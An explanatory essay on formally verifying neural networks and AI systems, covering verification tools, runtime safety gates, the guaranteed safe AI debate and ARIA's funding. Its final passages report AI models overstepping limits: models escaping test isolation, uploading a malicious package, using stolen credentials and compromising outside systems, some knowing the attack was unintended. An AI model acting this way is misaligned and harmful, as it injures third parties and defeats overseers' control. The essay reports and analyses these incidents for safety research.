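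The error grows with depth. Suppose the designer adds a fourth neuron, ReLU(½h₁ − ½h₂), which always equals x₂, then feeds y and this new output through more copies of the same layers. The true range of y stays the same, but the calculated range doubles in width every two layers.

| Layers | Calculated range of y | True range of y | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 to 102 | 99 to 101 | Yes |
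| 4 | 96 to 104 | 99 to 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 92 to 108 | 99 to 101 | Yes |
| 8 | 84 to 116 | 99 to 101 | No |

With eight layers the proof fails, although the detector would never make a mistake on these readings.

Better tools keep track of where each value came from. If x₁ = 100 + a and x₂ = 40 + b, with a and b between −1 and 1, then h₁ = 140 + a + b and h₂ = 60 + a − b. Adding them and halving gives y = 100 + a, which is exact at any depth. A set of values described this way is called a zonotope.

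The calculation is exact only because every ReLU in the example receives a positive number. If a neuron's input could be anything from −2 to 3, ReLU changes its behaviour within that range. The tool can then approximate ReLU with a straight line and an error term, but these errors build up too. It can instead split the problem into one case where the input is negative and another where it is positive. This is exact, but 300 such neurons would give 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), the same problem as state explosion in agent programs.

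The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove properties that are true, though they don't prove false ones.

### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Guy Katz and colleagues made an early breakthrough with *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods. It solves the linear parts of a network with a standard algorithm and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, temporarily allows mismatches between the inputs and outputs of ReLUs. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, which often avoids most of the splitting.

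Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property was that the network must never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This guarantee is more useful than local robustness because it covers a whole class of dangerous situations. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished.

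The leading tool today is α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to calculate straight-line bounds. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and if they are still too loose, it splits neurons into cases. It won the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

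| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness of image classifiers | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
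| VGG16 | 138 million | Local robustness, from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools can now solve every ACAS Xu problem within two minutes. A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify, since α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG16 but only 62% for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer benchmark and left out the easiest problems, which lowers that rate. But transformers, which include large language models, also contain more kinds of operation that straight lines approximate badly, and the team had already cut the ones in the benchmark down to two or three layers.

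Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* discusses models with up to trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters has about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, is right on 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN can prove it both right and robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

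The tools also make mistakes. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that benchmark contains few false properties that could expose an error, and ten of ACT's answers elsewhere were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do. They also point out that many tools model networks with exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold when the network runs.

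### Turning an explanation into a proof

The tools described so far work without any explanation of how a network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such explanations, which could in principle shorten proofs about the network.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs for very small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. This is a stronger kind of result than local robustness. With four numbers from 0 to 63, the obvious proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs.

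A proof that needs less computation uses an explanation of how the model works, which is that it attends most to the largest number and copies that number to its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the next step as writing a verifier program that takes the model's parameters and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. In simplified form, the verifier can check for each pair of numbers that the larger one gets more attention. That takes 64² (4,096) comparisons, plus a calculation of how much the rest of the model could reduce accuracy.

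Gross and colleagues found that better explanations of a model gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the model that the explanation left out. This part behaves roughly like random noise, and its effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case at each step. These worst cases add up, much as they do in interval arithmetic.

Other researchers have since written compact proofs for transformers that do modular addition (as on a clock face) and related algebra. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models. AI systems that write proofs could help, but they would still need an explanation that covers enough of the model to give a useful bound.

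Work on real language models has aimed at narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether findings about attention in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, still hold when the input's numerical representation changes slightly. In the model's second layer, CROWN, an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN, certified only 0.2% of the findings, while a new method based on zonotopes certified 47.9%. However, GPT-2 has ten more layers, and the findings concern where the model directs its attention, not whether its answers are safe. *BlockCert* (2025) likewise certifies one block of a transformer at a time, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) explicitly does not attempt to verify whole language models.

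The interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have meanwhile moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

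Cammarata is more optimistic. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in the largest models. If he is right, explanations will become much easier to find, but a proof also has to cover the connections between neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes strong connections between parts of a model that are never active together on ordinary text. An explanation of the model's usual behaviour can leave these connections out, but a proof that a property holds for all inputs has to account for them, because an unusual input might activate both parts at once.

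### What faster tools would not solve

The problem of scale could ease. The time needed to verify ACAS Xu fell from days to minutes in nine years, and AI is starting to speed up the development of verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build one, Vibecheck, in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 problems settled. A gap of several thousandfold in size is still very large, particularly as the difficulty can grow exponentially, but nobody has proved that useful properties of large networks are infeasible to verify.

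Even if a tool could verify a trillion-parameter model in a minute, an engineer would still have to specify the property to verify. Engineers can do this for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and its outputs are five kinds of advice. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, and nobody knows how to write "harmless" as a condition on text. The sentence "give the patient 10 milligrams" may be correct for one patient and fatal for another. Whether it does harm depends on the patient, on who reads it and on what they do next, and the text may contain none of this information.

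Local robustness is a poor substitute here. A tiny change to a pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. An engineer could instead train a second network to recognise harmful text, then prove that the language model never produces anything this network rejects. The specification gap would then lie in the second network, which might have learned the wrong criteria for harm.

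The safeNLP benchmark shows the difficulty on a small scale. Its networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark takes many reworded versions of each sentence, uses a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains them. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, so a proof can miss a real failure. Some points inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be one that no user could type.

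### Verifying a gate

If nobody can state the right property for the whole network, engineers can still state some properties of its actions. They can use a runtime monitor, described earlier, as a gate between the network and the equipment it controls. If the network proposes an action a that is not allowed in the current state s, the gate substitutes a safe one, such as stopping. The engineer then proves:

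for every state s and every proposed action a: gate(s, a) ∈ allowed(s)

The proof holds for any output of the network, so the network's size no longer matters. The gate for the hospital robot might be a few dozen lines of ordinary code, far fewer than seL4's 8,700.

The gate can also be a network, if it is small enough to verify. One suggestion from safeNLP is to use verified classifiers like its own to screen the inputs of larger language systems. The proof would cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but it would still have the problem with the boxes.

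A gate works only if every command has to pass through it. If the agent can reach the motors by another route or edit the gate's code, the theorem no longer covers what the robot does. The engineer therefore also has to isolate the gate from the agent, which verified kernels like seL4 are designed to do. A gate also can't make the network competent. It can guarantee that the robot never drives with a low battery, but a robot that never moves also satisfies that property.

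The hardest part is listing the allowed actions. Checking the rule "never drive when the battery is low" takes only a battery reading, but checking "never send a message that leads someone to harm a patient" requires predicting what people will do with the message. In proposals for guaranteed safe AI, the verifier is given a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the world, which is meant to supply such predictions.

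## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a framework in which the proof includes predictions about the effects of an AI's actions. They argued that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They compared AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about 25% of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to below 0.4%.

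### Three components

A guaranteed safe AI system combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier calculates how well the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. For each state and action, the world model m gives the probabilities of what happens next. If the specification limits the probability of harm, the guarantee has this form:

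P(harm | π, m) ≤ δ

Here δ is the highest acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. For events with no known probability, such as a passer-by stepping in front of the robot, the world model can allow a range of probabilities, and the risk must not exceed δ for any of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also ranked ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

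| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests based on templates |
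| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some terms | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
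| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Guided search that would also cover every input eventually |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known figure for what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The guaranteed safe AI proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But a guarantee is only as good as its weakest component, so even a level 10 proof that people could read would give a weak guarantee if it relied on a level 1 simulator they could not inspect.

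### A worked example: the robot's battery

Suppose an AI system chooses the hospital robot's route, a gate checks each move, and the charge must never fall below 5%. Let b be the charge in percent and d the distance to the charger in minutes of driving. The world model assumes that the robot uses at most 2 percentage points of charge a minute and that nothing blocks its way to the charger.

Each minute the AI proposes a move that would leave the robot at a new distance d′. The gate allows it only if:

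b − 2 ≥ 2d′ + 5

Otherwise the robot drives towards the charger, or charges if it is already there. If the robot has 32% charge and is 12 minutes from the charger, the AI might propose driving a minute further. The robot would then need 31% and might have only 30%, so the gate sends it back.

The proof shows that if b ≥ 2d + 5 holds at the start, it holds after every minute:

1. If the gate allows the move, the charge afterwards is at least b − 2, which the gate has already compared with 2d′ + 5.
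2. If the gate refuses, the robot gets a minute closer to the charger. Its charge is at least 2d + 5 − 2, which equals 2(d − 1) + 5.

Since d is never negative, the charge never falls below 5%, so the probability of failure under the world model is zero, whatever the AI proposes. This is roughly a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier on Dalrymple and colleagues' scales.

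An old battery might use 4 points in a minute on a steep ramp, however. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The table applies this to the robot, with one step a minute.

| Chance of a model error per minute | Guarantee for an eight-hour shift | Guarantee for a year of daily shifts |
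|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.3% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 83.9% |

These are minimum figures, and the robot would often do better because its reserve can absorb a small error. But the proof of zero risk now gives a much weaker guarantee that depends on ε, which engineers have to measure because the proof can't supply it. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in a million minutes, they would need about three million minutes of driving without one, or nearly six years for a single robot running day and night.

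The guarantee therefore still depends on testing, but the tests cover the battery and the building instead of the AI. This helps because the hospital can install a new AI without starting again. But a new AI might prefer a route over a ramp that the old one rarely used, which would change the error rate.

Engineers can also make the world model more cautious. If they assume that the robot uses up to 4 points a minute, errors become rarer, but a fully charged robot can count on travelling only 11 minutes away from the charger instead of 23, because it also needs charge to get back.

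### The only path to safety?

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. They wanted AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this code. They did not expect most of it to be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify.

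The plan is attractive because people would have to trust only the program that checks the proof, not the AI that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with just 300 lines of code.

Their argument that there is no other path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from them. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

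This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely. But axioms about a machine in the physical world leave things out. If they don't mention the age of a robot's battery, nobody can prove that the robot will reach its charger, because some robots that fit the description have worn-out batteries, even if this one has a new battery. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. Failing to find a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an attack exists.

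*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, is more moderate. It recommends proof alongside testing and other methods, and points out that small successes, such as a verified remote off switch, would be useful even if the larger plans failed.

### Models of biology and society

The most common objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI systems to produce DNA designs only if they were "provably safe for humans". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that proving this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds, who has helped maintain a widely used tool for property-based testing, is not hostile to the field. Other critics note that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple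 cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model must be sound but need not be precise. To show that a virus can't infect people, for instance, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A rule based on this test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the whole body. This is a good answer for that route to harm, but DNA can also be dangerous in other ways, such as by giving bacteria the gene for a toxin, and each would need its own sound rule.

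Omohundro has since given a simpler answer, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could probably prove this with existing methods, at least for the machine's software. But the proof would no longer establish that the permitted sequences are safe for humans, because that would be left to the board's judgement.

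People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This could work in a hospital corridor, where engineers can assume that people move in any direction at up to a certain speed. It fails for a chatbot, because a reader might do almost anything with an answer, so the chatbot would be safe in every case only if it never answered. Defenders of the proposal accept that it doesn't suit chatbots and recommend it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the most widely used AI systems.

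Critics also object that even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Defenders again propose using limits instead of exact values. If the battery gauge can be wrong by up to 3 points, the gate can subtract 3 from every reading. This works as long as the uncertainty stays small, but in a system where small differences grow quickly, the limits soon become too wide to be useful, as they did for the deeper networks in the previous section.

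### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds argued that the framework shifts the problem without solving it. Developers no longer have to show directly that the AI is safe, but they have to convince everyone that the world model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time working out what could go wrong and why.

Defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. Moving the difficulty from the AI to the world model can also reduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, the battery is easier to understand than the AI that plans the route. The move doesn't help when the world model has to include human behaviour, which may be as hard to understand as the AI.

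Dalrymple and colleagues argue more ambitiously that good world models must be possible. They reason that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires accurate predictions, so people should be able to build accurate models too. But an AI's predictions may take a form that nobody can audit. The guarantee also has to cover every plan the AI might try, even though the AI needs only one that works.

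World models can also go out of date. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a proof could become irrelevant if physicists revise their theories. For most machines, worn parts are a more immediate concern. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system and switching to a trusted backup if events contradict the model. They also suggest short-term guarantees that developers would have to renew. Renewal isn't enough by itself, because 365 guarantees of 99.5% still combine to about 17%, as the battery table shows, so someone also has to inspect the battery between shifts and correct the model.

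The specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an action causes harm if it leads to a worse outcome than some default and another action would have led to a better outcome. The definition is exact, but someone still has to choose the default. If the robot recharges and delivers a painkiller ten minutes late, whether it harmed the patient depends on what counts as a normal wait.

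The right answer can also change with events. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. This may be harmless until a new pathogen appears that uses a similar binding mechanism.

Even a sound gate has no effect on systems that do not use it. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that a simple loop can turn an AI that only gives advice into an agent that acts on it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which all powerful hardware requires proofs. Getting every major chip maker and government to agree to it is a political problem, which proofs cannot solve. Buyers would also need to know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Digital signatures and tamper-resistant chips could help, but critics expect that people would still have to inspect the machines.

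### Omohundro's answer to the adoption record

Omohundro accepts that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he argues that the past is a poor guide, because AI will create much more powerful adversaries and will also make proofs much easier to write.

Intel invested heavily in formal proof after its costly division bug, which supports the idea that greater need can change behaviour. Recent events also support his prediction about adversaries. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Some of the agents recognised that nobody intended the attack and took part anyway. Proofs have also become easier to produce.

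AI also reduces the work of testing, the main alternative to proof, so proof doesn't automatically gain an advantage. It probably does gain one in computer security, because capable attackers look for the unusual cases that tests miss and ordinary users rarely come across.

Omohundro's answer is less convincing where the main obstacle was that nobody could state what to prove. Manufacturers of autonomous aircraft had no agreed rules to verify their software against, and making proofs easier to produce would not have supplied any. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a system with this property would still admit a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

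Omohundro also blames the neglect of formal methods on sceptics, especially De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whose 1979 article he thinks set computer science back by decades. But Intel, Matra and Amazon Web Services adopted formal methods despite that article, which suggests the scepticism mattered less than whether a method suited the problem.

### Arguments that proof is impossible

Some researchers argue that no amount of effort could produce a proof of safety for advanced AI. Most of their arguments build on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Consider a robot with these instructions:

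```
run(any_program)
drive_down_the_stairs()
```

Suppose a robot is programmed to run another program and then drive down the stairs. It drives down the stairs only if that other program stops. A checker that could judge the safety of every such robot could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI.

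*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues that engineers need to check only the program they are building, not every possible program, and can design it so that a proof is possible. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no general method can settle every mathematical statement. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends building AI from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that it always stops.

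This reply is correct, and the battery gate is a small example of such a design, but it doesn't show that engineers can build a general AI in the same way. CSER itself warned that programs can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice. Großmann summarises several newer results showing that safety checks are extremely slow or impossible in general, but notes that these results concern the worst case and do not cover every restricted system.

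Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that under strict definitions no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A safe system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume is safe. An AGI can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A simplified version of their proof uses a program G that asks the AI whether G will stop. If the AI answers yes, G runs forever. If it gives any other answer, G stops immediately. A safe AI can't answer yes, because its answer would then be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but a safe AI can never give that answer.

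The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on guaranteed safe AI. The AI fails on a puzzle about its own answers, and replying "don't know" to it does no harm. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice, might allow all three properties together.

Self-modification is a more serious challenge. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system, though this may take impractically long. But an AI that rewrites itself may become a system that nobody has checked. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always determine whether the change alters a system's safety status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting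 guarantee.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem covers both safe and unsafe systems, but the conclusion is about systems already known to be safe. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer at most one input. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, so a checker that always answers "unsafe" is never wrong.

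The question is undecidable for other kinds of self-modification, but developers can still prove properties of the parts that stay fixed. The battery proof holds after any change to the AI because it covers every move the AI could propose. It stops applying only if the AI can change or bypass the gate.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that an evolving system can fool any verifier that accepts correct evidence and observes only a limited number of inputs. This is a strong argument against relying on tests. A proof about the gate's code avoids the problem because it covers every input without running the program on any of them.

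Gumbau Mezquita points out that these designs have drawbacks. An AI that must prove each action safe will have to forgo some safe actions because their proofs are too long. If it has to stop for a new check after every change to itself, it will also be unavailable part of the time.

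## Who has paid for formal AI safety

Somebody has to want a safety guarantee enough to accept these drawbacks. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a research programme on such guarantees. Leading AI companies had serious accidents in 2026 and spent a lot on safety afterwards, but not on proofs.

### ARIA's original plan

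David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and work began in mid-2024. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI's decisions through only if they came with a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. According to the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), ARIA also had the political aim of using its demonstrations to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

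The work had three parts. In the first, mathematicians would define a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, and programmers would build software to store and check them. ARIA lists 22 theory teams, 16 of them led from universities. The software and its user interfaces had a budget of £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. For the second part, ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning that would produce the models and proofs.

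The third part was applications, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that ARIA funded nine teams for this part in 2025. The teams were to lay the groundwork for a second, larger phase.

### How the plan changed

That second phase never took place. ARIA changed the programme several times between November 2025 and May 2026.

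| When | Change | Reason ARIA gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award and moved the money to tools | Ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities |
| Early 2026 | Dropped the second phase of physical-world applications and turned to cybersecurity | AI had advanced faster than expected, and cybersecurity had the most urgent need |
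| By May 2026 | Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme, became director, and Dalrymple became an adviser | Dalrymple decided to change roles once the technical foundations were in place |
| May 2026 | Stopped relying on international agreement about gatekeepers and focused on making society more resilient | A timely agreement had become "less likely" |

The first decision was to stop the £18 million funding call shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's technology chief then asked why they didn't just stop.

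ARIA's reason for dropping the physical-world applications is more informative about demand. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, now describes that hypothesis as false. A customer who can already use a very capable general model has little reason to accept a restricted one, unless a regulator or insurer insists.

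The critics' main objection was that world models would be too hard to build. ARIA did not say that this had proved true, and the programme lost its expected market before anyone could test the objection on a large system. Cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty, because a specification for network software doesn't need a model of human cells or human behaviour. Ammann still hopes to move on to areas such as energy and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

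### Proofs against hackers

ARIA offered £20 million for the new work in May 2026. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that hackers succeed by finding an input that makes code behave in a way its designers did not intend, so a proof that rules out all such behaviour would leave no such input to find. The argument covers only attacks on the code itself, not those that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, compromise suppliers or measure physical side effects such as timing. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

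Each team works in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building a component and proving its security properties. An independent red team, which can watch the whole process, then spends a week trying to break the result. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose a new target. This is a sensible way to look for a specification gap, because the red team can try to exploit anything the specification left out.

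The approach has a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme once led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel ran on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, and withstood attacks by experts.

By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA calls adoption by outside users the programme's "ultimate test of success", but its main page lists no component in operational use outside the programme.

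The team closest to adoption is led by HASH, a start-up that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with industrial partners, but this is still well short of adoption. The cybersecurity projects have had little time to produce anything, since they could not have started before September 2026.

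ARIA's funding is also weaker evidence of demand than Intel's spending on proofs, because Intel paid to protect its own products, while ARIA funds research it hopes others will use. Publicly funded work can still reach commercial products, as seL4 did after many years.

ARIA has since opened a second programme, Scaling Trust, to make interactions between AI agents secure. Its budget is nearly £50 million (Almeida, 2026, *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research*), but only part of this is for formal proof.

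Dalrymple suggested another source of demand. AI companies need difficult tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. Companies might therefore adopt ARIA's tools to make their models more capable. That would help pay for the tools, but the companies would be buying a training method and might never ask for a guarantee about their own products.

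### What company rules and laws require

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*. In the April 2025 version, the company promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For "Critical" capability, the promise also covers development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation. A proof could help persuade them, but the framework doesn't require one. It also has no equivalent of aviation's DO-333, which specifies which tests a proof can replace.

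OpenAI came closer to the aviation model in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. OpenAI called that ideal an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

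Safety cases are probably the best opportunity to bring formal proof into company rules. In a safety case, a developer has to support each claim with evidence, and a proof would be very strong evidence for some claims, such as that a test environment has no connection to the internet. But the developer could also use tests and expert opinion.

The law creates little demand either. OpenAI explains in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU requires the makers of the most capable general models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to reduce the risks they find. Its code of practice mentions techniques that give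 quantitative safety guarantees only as one example of a possible safeguard.

None of these rules requires proof. The EU's wording could eventually favour it, since regulators might expect proofs once they were common enough to count as the state of the art. That would help proof spread if it was already catching on, but it gives no company a reason to be the first to use it.

Liability has a similar limitation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed for new US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pacing of frontier development. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take "reasonable care". A company could use a proof as evidence of care, but a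 court is unlikely to call a company careless for relying on tests while no competitor proves anything comparable.

### The accidents of 2026

Intel turned to formal proof after an expensive mistake, so one might have expected the accidents of 2026 to have the same effect on AI companies. Anthropic described four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case, a Claude model in a hacking exercise broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment had left it connected.

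In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a separate accident that OpenAI's models caused during internal tests of their hacking abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, the AI platform mentioned earlier.

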